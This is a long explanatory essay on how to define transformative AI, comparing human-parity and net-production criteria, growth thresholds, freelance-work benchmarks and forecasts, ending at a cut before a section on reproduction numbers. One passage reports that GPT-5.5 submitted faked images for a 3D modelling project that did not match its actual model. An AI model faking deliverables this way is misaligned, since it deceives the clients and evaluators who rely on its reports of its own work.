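# Defining transformative AI: matching human workers or producing more than it uses

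## What transformative AI means and why its threshold is disputed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky (2016) proposed this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder he then led. Forecasters and economists adopted the term, and it is still in use. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, renamed its whole AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" in its *AI Program Update* (2025).

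People who use the term disagree about what a system must be able to do to cause such a change. Some hold that AI becomes transformative when it can do the work of people, up to the best experts, at a competitive cost. Others hold that machines run by AI need only produce more than they use up, even if they do most jobs worse than a person would. AI might cross one of these thresholds years before the other, so anyone who wants to anticipate the change has to decide which to watch.

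### Karnofsky's definition and the size of the change

Karnofsky thought his short definition left too much to judgement, so he added a longer one. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
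- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

He expected anything on this list to meet the short definition too, but meeting one doesn't strictly imply meeting the other. AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 might go unused, and a revolution might come from something not on the list.

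"Transformative AI" was meant to be a looser term than related ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A system that was superb at reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, but could do little else, would be neither. It might still speed up science enough for Karnofsky to count it as transformative, so the original text does not require AI to equal people. But the text's most measurable case, which concerns jobs and wages, does compare machines with human workers at a similar cost.

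He had a larger change in mind than most readers assumed. Open Philanthropy later published a short note because most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had perhaps heard too much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which normally refers to something far smaller. The note charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On those measures, the rise that followed the first industrial revolution is much bigger than any change that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later waves of industrialisation.

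The figures come from Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* Average life expectancy worldwide was probably between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it had risen about 36 years above its earlier peak. World output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. His other measures are the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy captured per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies.

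The energy and military series cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser found no long-run measure of happiness or social life, but the gap between the two eras is so wide that these weaknesses hardly affect the lesson about scale. His caveat about causation matters more for AI. He assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the rise, but adds that this is quite plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove. If historians cannot settle what caused the largest change on record, we should not expect it to be easy to show that AI caused a future one.

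Speed is a further source of confusion. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab attributes to Karnofsky the idea of a transition as large as the earlier ones "but occurring over a much shorter time period". His 2016 wording does not include this condition. Many people who discuss transformative AI expect it to work fast, but that is a forecast, not part of the term's original meaning.

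### Levels of transformation, and growth as a yardstick

Consultancies and governments also call AI transformative, usually meaning something on the scale of a useful new technology. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clarify the term by asking what all transformative changes have in common. They concluded that such changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Trying to abolish electricity now, for instance, would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and extremity (how far they move the measures of human progress), which together define three levels of transformative change.

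| Level | Change that the AI could bring about | Past comparison | Possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible change across most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical conversation with machines; automated decision-making |
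| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's definition belongs in the bottom row, and the dispute over thresholds concerns that row too. People who disagree about whether AI is already transformative may just be referring to different rows.

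Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology is known to have produced the most extreme kind of change, though clusters of technologies have, perhaps together with other social factors. They think AI may be unusual here because it is more a method for producing many inventions, from language processing to robotic learning, than a single invention. On their account, a collection of separate services that together cover most jobs could bring radical change, even if no single system matches a human being.

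The levels sort changes by kind but set no numerical threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, supplied one. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (AXRP, 2021), she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. The draft report she was discussing expresses this impact as a growth rate. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now if people used it everywhere it was profitable. With current growth at 2–3% a year, that means 20–30%.

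An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 23 to 35 years at 2–3% growth, about 3.8 years at 20%, and about 2.6 years at 30%. Few economists consider even 6% growth plausible for this century, so 20–30% is a very high threshold.

A growth rate can be measured, which is an advantage over "comparable to the industrial revolution", but it misses some futures. Suppose the world economy grows by only 1% a year for the next 150 years, ending up about four and a half times its present size, while AI systems gradually take over the decisions that matter, until whatever values they act on have become permanent. The growth figures would look unremarkable. Yet this is one of the outcomes that most worries people concerned about transformative AI, and it seems odd not to call the AI transformative just because the change came slowly. Cotra concedes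 in a footnote to her report that AI could be transformative without affecting output in the way the growth measure requires.

Attribution is also difficult. If growth did rise tenfold, software would be one cause among several, and an economist would have to decide how large its contribution must be. Total growth is no better a test than acceleration. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and, by one estimate, about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, when computers became indispensable. By that standard, one could argue that software has already brought about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which is plainly not what Karnofsky or Cotra meant. The growth definition works best as a sufficient condition. If AI made the world economy double every three years, it would count as transformative, but slower growth would leave the question open.

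### Effect, capability and deployment

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three things that a definition can refer to. The first is an effect on the world, such as a tenfold rise in growth. The second is capability, meaning what a system can do if people use it. The third is deployment, meaning how much people actually use it.

Self-driving cars show how long deployment can lag behind capability. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by July 2023, and lost. In his post "Self-driving car bets" on the online forum LessWrong, he counted Phoenix, in 2022, as the first city that might have met the bar. Driverless cars were carrying passengers by then, but the bet required them in ten cities. By 2026 the operator Waymo listed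 eleven. He would have won earlier if the bet had required only capability, and might still not have won if it had required an effect such as a fall in road deaths.

The definitions so far mix capability, deployment and effect. Karnofsky's case about jobs and wages concerns only capability, since it would be met once the systems could do the work at the right price, whether or not anyone used them. His case about science combines a capability with an effect, because people must later credit the resulting technology with the transition. Cotra's growth test measures a capability by the effect the software would have if people used it wherever that was profitable, so actual deployment does not matter. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly define each level by AI's *potential* for change, arguing that nobody can say for certain in advance what a system will bring about.

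The effect-based definition does not suffice, mainly because an effect can be confirmed only afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead. An observer in that year would have waited decades for life expectancy or incomes to rise. Forecasters and governments are in the same position. In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and a forecast of that kind requires an event that can be dated. A government that wants to prepare needs a sign that appears early enough to act on. Both therefore look for a capability that reliably comes before the effect.

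Economists have taken the same approach. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a September 2025 conference to assume a capability and work out what would follow. They described that capability as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

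Defining transformative AI by a capability is useful only if there is good reason to think that the transformation follows from it. One contributor, Ben Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow human adoption would hold back innovation even if AI supplied unlimited intelligence. Two others, Coyle and Poquiz, warned that national output statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services, so part of the effect might never appear in the growth figures. The two sides give different accounts of how the capability would lead to the transformation.

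### Labour, capital and intermediate inputs

Their accounts use a few terms from economics, which a bicycle factory can illustrate. The factory's *labour* is the hours that people spend welding, painting and keeping the books. Its *capital* is the building and the welding machines, which wear out gradually over years. Its *intermediate inputs* are the steel tubing, tyres and electricity that other firms produced and that the factory uses up as it works.

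If the factory sells bicycles for $10 million in one year and spends $6 million on tubing, tyres, power and other inputs, its value added is the remaining $4 million. A country's gross domestic product is the sum of value added across all producers in the country, apart from some adjustments for taxes. If wear reduces the value of the factory's machines by $1 million during the year, the factory has to set that much aside to stay as productive as it was, which leaves $3 million for wages and profit.

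If AI and robots take over the welding, painting and bookkeeping at a bicycle factory, they do the work of labour but are capital, because someone has to build the robots and computer chips and replace them when they fail. The factory's owner could compare each robot's hourly work with that of the worker it replaced. Or she could ask whether the bicycles are worth more than the steel, power and worn-out robots that went into them. A robot that does worse than the worker may still leave a surplus if it costs little to build and run, while one as skilled as a master welder may leave none if it breaks down every month.

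### Where the two criteria met

In the discussion of his post *Autonomous Vehicles*, Christiano gave a roughly 30% probability of transformative AI by July 2033. He defined it as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert one might want. A commenter objected that this was the wrong thing to look for. He argued that AI might remain worse than the best experts in many fields, and that all that mattered was whether the machines it controlled gathered more resources, or built more machines like themselves, than they used up.

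Christiano replied that he also did not think AI had to match experts in every field. He had used experts to specify how large the impact had to be, and he expected the systems that achieved it to be weaker than experts in some respects and stronger, faster or cheaper in others.

The threshold for transformative AI is still disputed. Under the human-parity criterion, AI is transformative when it can do the work of people, or of experts, at a competitive cost. Under the net-production criterion, it is transformative when the machines it runs produce more than they use up, regardless of how their skill compares with people's.

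## The case for measuring AI against people

Christiano used experts to describe the threshold, though he did not think AI had to equal every expert. Most people who forecast or build advanced AI also describe their target by comparing it to human workers, but they have different kinds of workers in mind.

Christiano's phrase was "low-cost simulations of arbitrary human experts". "Arbitrary" means any expert, such as an oncologist, a chip designer or a tax lawyer. "Low-cost" excludes a machine that matches an oncologist but costs more to use than she does to hire. He thought systems with this much economic impact would be enough to "end life as we know it one way or the other".

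On the AXRP podcast (Filan 2021), Cotra described a more modest worker, a "virtual human". This would be a program that could do the range of things a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. It would do no physical work. Cotra considered such a virtual professional "sufficient if not quite necessary" for her tenfold rise in growth.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the older term AGI. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, gives a newer definition in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer.

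To turn any of these phrases into a test, someone has to decide which people the machine must match, on which tasks, on how many of those tasks, and at what price. They also have to decide whether it needs a body.

| Version | Which people? | Which tasks? | What share? | What cost? | Robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts (2023) | Experts in any field | Whatever experts contribute | None fixed; total impact counts | Low | Not stated |
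| Virtual professional (2021) | A human worker | Remote work | The range one worker covers | About a worker's | Not needed |
| Charter test (2018) | "Humans", to be outperformed | Economically valuable work | Most | Not stated | Not stated |
| Computer tasks (2026) | Most experts | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most | Not stated | Excluded |

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company sells a program for $10 an hour that does everything a typical office employee can do from home, and does it slightly better. The program has no robot body, and the leading specialists are still better at every task.

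The program is a virtual professional, so it passes Cotra's test. Whether it passes OpenAI's depends on what "most" means. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that people could do about 34% of the tasks in American jobs remotely. A program that outperforms people at every remote task, but no others, would therefore fail if "most" means most tasks. It could pass if "most" is measured by wages. Remote tasks would account for more than half of all wages if they paid more than about 1.94 times as much as other tasks, since 0.34 × 1.94 is about 0.66, the share of the other tasks. Karnofsky's 2016 definition allowed for counting by jobs or by wages, but the Charter doesn't specify which to use.

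The program may or may not meet Christiano's version. An ordinary office worker can't design a new chip, and it isn't obvious that ten million of them could. But Christiano's criterion is economic impact, and ten million tireless workers at $10 an hour might have as much of it as a supply of cheap experts. Now suppose the program equals the best specialist in every field but costs $5,000 an hour. It would cost too much to meet Cotra's or Christiano's version, but OpenAI's wording has no cost condition.

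So when two people disagree about whether AI has reached human level, they may agree completely about what the machine can do.

### Why parity is a reasonable place to set the bar

The best argument for the criterion is that matching human experts would be enough to transform the economy. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate an expert, and the number of experts limits how much research, medicine, engineering and management a society gets. A trained program can be running on another computer within minutes. If it does an expert's work at a competitive price, the supply of expertise depends on how many chips people can build and power. Cotra thought a transformative model dropped into the world of 2021 would have doubled the economy within a couple of years. Even someone who doubts her figure can accept that such a change would be enormous.

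Parity is also easier to measure, because employers already know what human work costs and what a good result looks like. A client who pays a designer $200 for a logo can compare it with a machine's logo and choose. There is no comparable market for measuring what machines would produce if they had to cover all of their own inputs.

The third argument is that AI could speed up AI research. In *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Docker, 2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast, Cotra said this possibility had led her to lower her bar for transformative AI. She had once assumed that a transformative system would need to learn new things as efficiently as a person. She now thought that a system could do without this skill if it was good enough at software engineering, where data is plentiful and tests give quick feedback. If transformative AI were ten years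 of human research away, and such a system made research ten times faster, the wait would shrink to one year. On this view, AI has to match people in one occupation, which then helps to automate the others.

Cotra's arithmetic assumes that everything in those ten years speeds up. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts this. He told Live Science (*Could AI ever build itself?*, 2026) that an AI cannot keep improving itself unless it can also enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. If two of the ten years are spent waiting for chips and experiments, speeding up the other eight tenfold leaves a total of 2.8 years, not one. Experiments in using AI to improve AI have been modest so far. One system, A-Evolve-Training, spent four rounds trying training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters and improved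 its benchmark scores slightly.

Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. She expected AI to be used first in areas with little regulation, such as programming and trading, and to make up for slow experiments by simulating more and running many trials in parallel. She also pointed out that most economic progress comes from small, little-known improvements, which she thought would be easier to automate than insights like Einstein's. That seems right about most industrial research, and it makes the research argument plausible, though the size of the speed-up remains uncertain.

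### Experts as a unit of measurement

Christiano's clarification uses experts to set how large the economic impact must be, so a system weaker than experts in some respects can still qualify. Similarly, engineers rate engines in horsepower without requiring them to do everything a horse does.

Cotra described the same thing to Docker as two overlapping circles: the first transformative systems would do much of what people do, sometimes better and sometimes worse, and people and AI would each have skills the other lacked. AI that beats people at everything would come later, perhaps with the help of the first systems' research. She did think transformative AI needed some minimum level of ability, and told Filan that a machine far less capable than a person in many ways would not have been transformative if someone had trained it in 2021.

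The clarification answers an easy objection, that AI could transform the world while remaining a poor plumber or a dull novelist. But it also makes the criterion harder to test, and testability was part of what made parity attractive. An employer can check whether a program writes contracts as well as a lawyer. If the program is superb at contracts, mediocre at negotiation and hopeless at site visits, whether it has the same economic impact as a cheap lawyer depends on how firms reorganise around it, which nobody can check in advance. Christiano's test is more sensible, but anyone who applies it in advance has to rely on an economic model.

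Cotra also guessed that the human skill AI would take longest to match is learning something totally new from little experience. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to this. It places an AI in a small game-like world without instructions, leaving it to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve nearly all of these worlds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 and needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. It used a custom setup that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the foundation's standard setup, which deletes that reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7%.

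The higher figure seems fairer for comparing AI with people, who also remember what they have just tried. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The result weakens Cotra's guess, but both figures come from closed puzzles with fixed rules, so it is little evidence of how AI would handle an employee's first month in an unfamiliar office.

### Famous theorems and freelance jobs

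In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The conjecture, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. If the standard is "arbitrary human experts", AI has matched or surpassed them in at least part of mathematics. Results from the same month for ordinary paid work are much less impressive.

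The Remote Labor Index comes close to the comparison an employer would make. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 self-contained projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Together, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An AI agent (a model that can operate software and carry out long series of steps) attempts each project from start to finish. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

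When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) gives the ranking for 10 November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9% |
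| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | Google | 17.1% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and the Center for AI Safety describes the trend as doubling every three months. A score of 41% can double only once more, so the pace must slow soon even if the systems keep improving. The agents do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and collecting data. They struggle when many files must be consistent with one another, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, and they often fail at programming projects too.

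The index also contains some evidence about cost, which most definitions of parity mention only vaguely or not at all. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in the July round Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and other models up to $50. Freelancers had earned a median of $200 per project in the index. Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the projects it attempted, so if it had used its full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $930. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, each would cost about $363. The real costs were probably lower, since $150 was a ceiling, but a client would also have to pay someone to sort the good results from the bad.

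That sorting is hard. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that its geometry didn't match them. The July round also undermined a common forecasting assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That pattern holds in some kinds of programming but did not hold across these freelance projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of nearly 29.

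Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested met the employee standard.

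A score of 65% includes partial credit, so it is further from parity than it may look. An employee who delivered only two-thirds of what every assignment required would soon lose the job. Hong and colleagues also explain why AI tends to look better on ordinary benchmarks than at work. Researchers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones rather than from people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks. Real assignments also involve finding out what the colleague who asked for the work wanted.

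Even the freelance index excludes manual work, conversations with the client and assignments that run for months. Its 41.3% is a share of one sample of computer projects, and the share of all paid work would surely be lower.

The labour market has also changed little so far. *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, by the economist Luis Garicano, puts American unemployment at 4.1%, half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, since employers take time to adopt new tools. It is better evidence against the idea that AI can already replace typical workers cheaply and easily, because firms would then have had a strong reason to adopt it quickly.

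### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era". In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Ina Fried (2026) reports that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim to have reached AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived.

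The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus published his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points.

Brockman said that everyone defines AGI differently and that it had become more of a mission concept, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which took his remarks from the Financial Times. Yet OpenAI had written AGI clauses into investment agreements with Microsoft and Amazon worth billions of dollars, and a contract needs a more precise definition. The company had already begun to move away from the term. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that gave AGI less prominence than the Charter had, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

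On the Charter's wording, the evidence is against Brockman. A system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" should at least equal freelancers on most freelance computer jobs, but Astra did so on about a fifth of them. OpenAI's own figures are higher but still short of mastery. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Astra clearly improved on earlier models in autonomy, the other half of the definition. On a test of operating a computer, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and got more tasks right.

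Other researchers use the term differently. George Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate, so he thinks AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and that today's models therefore don't qualify. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That extra speed might be enough for Cotra or Christiano, since they include speed and price in what they measure.

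Some people also switch between meanings of AGI without noticing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, about a panel discussion where the moderator had defined AGI as matching the best human experts at everything. Some people there expected this within five years, yet also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she pressed them, they fell back on a weaker definition, under which AGI more or less existed already. Governments and employers can't use a forecast if the meaning of AGI changes when the forecaster is questioned.

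### Why no single date will do

Forecasters have nevertheless predicted when AI will match people, and the predicted dates have moved closer. The forecasts in the table are for different events, so the table doesn't show how a single forecast changed over time.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Enough affordable computing power to train a transformative model | Even odds by 2050 |
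| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with the lower bar for learning | Even odds by about 2040 |
| Machine learning researchers, in a survey discussed in 2022 | Machines do every task better than human workers | Even odds by 2059 |
| Christiano, 2023 | Impact as large as cheap simulations of any expert | About 30% by July 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
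| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Cotra's first forecast spanned a wide range of dates. Her model gave roughly an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100, and she chose 2050 as a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision, according to a summary by Epoch AI. The survey deserves less weight. Cotra pointed out to Docker that the researchers gave later dates for some individual tasks, such as automating their own field, than for machines doing everything, which cannot be right. Machine learning researchers had also underestimated recent progress. In a contest that began in 2021, they and professional forecasters expected AI to reach 50% on two benchmarks around 2026, but it did so in 2022.

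Christiano's 30% was a considered guess after thousands of hours on the subject, and he noted that the researchers he most respected thought it too low. He had just lost his bets on driverless cars, which taught him that "pretty good" can be a long way from "actually good enough". The Remote Labor Index supports this, though progress since 2023 has been so fast that his 30% now looks cautious.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published the most aggressive of these forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. All of the update's authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is relevant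 to whether AI will replace the best AI researchers, but much less so to the second event they forecast, because "virtually all tasks" includes many that AI researchers never do. Their numbers are consistent with AI replacing the best AI researchers while top experts in other fields still outperform it.

Uneven ability makes it hard to date when AI matches human workers, even within one job. Suppose a project has twenty steps, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the project without error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% reliability per step, that figure rises to 82%. A small gain in skill can therefore take a system from useless to useful at one kind of work while barely affecting its usefulness for work with fewer steps or more tolerant clients. This may partly explain why the automation rate rose from 17.9% to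 41.3% between two successive versions of Fable.

Progress isn't steady from one release to the next. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using a rival model for most of his work. Mollick watched Fable 5.2 write six games for a tiny keyboard that has no public instructions, but still called it only "almost" AGI because it falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

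AI may already have reached parity with people in mathematical proof. It has not yet done so in architectural modelling, and parity in manual trades depends on robots as well as software. A forecaster could give separate dates for adequacy, parity and supremacy in each sector. A forecaster who wants a single date for the whole economy has to decide how many weak spots AI can still have at that point. If it can have none, the date is when AI masters the last human task, which could come long after the economy has changed radically.

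## The case for asking whether machines produce more than they use

A forecaster can ignore skill and look at what the machines consume and produce, which avoids having to decide how many weak spots AI may still have. The commenter who objected to Christiano's definition proposed this in the discussion under *Self driving car bets* (2023). Gerald, as another participant called him, had worked on self-driving car software for several years.

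Gerald called a surplus of production over consumption "criticality", a word from nuclear physics. A chain reaction in uranium is critical when each atom that splits causes, on average, one more to split. If the average is above one, the reaction grows until something stops it. Gerald used the word loosely, for any system whose gains exceed its losses.

### Four stages of self-sustaining gain

Gerald distinguished four stages, each with its own limit.

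| Stage | Gains exceed losses when | What ends the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | News of AI products, improvements and revenue attracts more money than the industry spends over the same period | Investors run out of money or find better uses for it |
| Economic | AI systems earn more than they cost, counting research, hardware, legal liability and compliance | No task remains that AI can do more cheaply than a person |
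| Physical | Machines run by AI do most, but not all, of the work of making more such machines, from mining to assembly | There are too few people for the remaining tasks |
| Full AGI | AI can teach itself any task with clear, objective feedback, which includes every task in making chips and robots | Usable materials in the solar system run out |

Gerald believed in 2023 that the AI industry had already entered the investment stage, in which it attracts more money than it spends. An industry can do this without producing anything that covers its costs, as many internet companies did before the crash of 2000. Reaching this stage reflects investors' confidence and has little to do with whether machines produce a surplus.

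The economic stage involves a surplus, but Gerald didn't expect that surplus to bring exponential growth, because he thought each additional AI service would be worth less than the one before. His example was Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which cost $30 a month although he thought it obviously saved an average office worker far more than that in labour. The example shows that buyers keep most of the value, but not that additional services are worth less. His conclusion still seems reasonable, since a company that sells tax advice will eventually run out of people who need it.

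In the physical and full AGI stages, machines produce more machines, so growth can compound. Gerald thought that in the full AGI stage this growth could continue until machines had mined the Moon, Mars, Mercury and the asteroids. Even then, he didn't require the machines to be self-sufficient, and considered it "perfectly fine" for people to keep supplying whatever the machines couldn't make.

The investment and economic stages use a *money account*, which compares revenue with cost, while the physical and full AGI stages use a *physical account*, which compares the machines, energy and materials a system produces with those it uses up. Gerald's forecast is hard to interpret because he moved between the two accounts. He wrote that full AGI criticality would probably not arrive before 2033, although one of the lesser stages might. When Christiano asked whether 30% was too high or too low for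 transformative AI by July 2033, Gerald answered with more definitions, and a reader complained that his conclusion was impossible to find. He eventually put the probability at 90%, and added that either economic or physical criticality would be transformative.

Most of that 90% presumably comes from the economic stage, since he had doubts about the robots. But the physical stage is a much better candidate for a new agricultural revolution, because an AI industry could cover its costs, as supermarket chains do, without causing a change on that scale.

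### Why clumsy machines might be enough

Gerald's machines might never learn to control general-purpose hands and might use a different arm for each task, compensating with better precision and eyesight. They might wire chip-making equipment wrongly, or drop parts in a work area and have to flush it clean, wasting all the raw materials. He didn't predict so much waste, but he thought it would be acceptable as long as the machines produced more than they used. They also wouldn't have to invent anything, since they could build variations on robots people had already designed, with chips no finer than existing ones.

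The arithmetic holds only if the machines find their mistakes quickly. Suppose it takes 50 steps to build a robot, and the machines get each step right 60% of the time. If nothing checks the work until the end, they almost never produce a working robot (0.6⁵⁰ is about eight in a trillion). If a test follows every step and the machines can redo the ones that fail, the robot takes about 83 attempts on average, two-thirds more than if they made no mistakes.

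Gerald thought manufacturing was full of such tests. Engineers can check whether a solar panel delivers power in sunlight. They can measure a modified chip's top speed, power use and error rate, and test its parts separately, down to single transistors. He claimed that more than 99% of the problems in building robots and computers can be tested this way, though he gave no source for the figure. His exceptions were tasks such as persuading officials to grant land and mining permits.

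A trial lawyer gets far less feedback. She might argue one case before a jury every six months, and the verdict might depend on the judge, the jurors or that week's news. An AI that treated cancer would have to wait years to learn which patients survived. Gerald therefore expected AI to master mines and factories while it was still unreliable in law, medicine and economics. He even said that many human experts in such fields are "just faking it", because nobody lives long enough to learn from so few results.

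Learning speeds can differ enormously. By the usual statistical standards, telling a method that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 55% of the time takes roughly 1,600 trials of each. A robot practising a one-minute assembly step would need a little over two days to run these trials, while the lawyer would need 1,600 years.

Another participant, who posted as O O, was not persuaded. Courts have left vast records of past cases, which developers could use to train a program that evaluates legal arguments. Lawyers already rehearse in mock trials, which an AI could simulate. A good strategy only has to win more cases than the alternatives would. Chip designers also wait a long time for some results, because a new architecture takes time to build and verify. One could add that a thousand copies of an AI lawyer, pooling their results, would collect the necessary 3,200 verdicts in less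 than two years.

Progress since 2023 supports Gerald on the value of quick feedback but not on the order of events. AI has done extremely well in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. But the freelance jobs that AI agents do best include logos and advertisements, where quality is partly a matter of taste. Robots remained far behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but added that it was improving rapidly.

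A learner also needs examples and attempts that waste little when they fail. Developers had plenty of internet text to train on, but hardly any records of what a hand feels as it tightens a bolt. Writing a bad paragraph wastes almost nothing, but assembling a motor badly ruins the motor. Gerald knew that robots would need huge amounts of video and better simulations for practice, but he seems to have underestimated how much this would delay the factories relative to the offices.

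### The reproduction number

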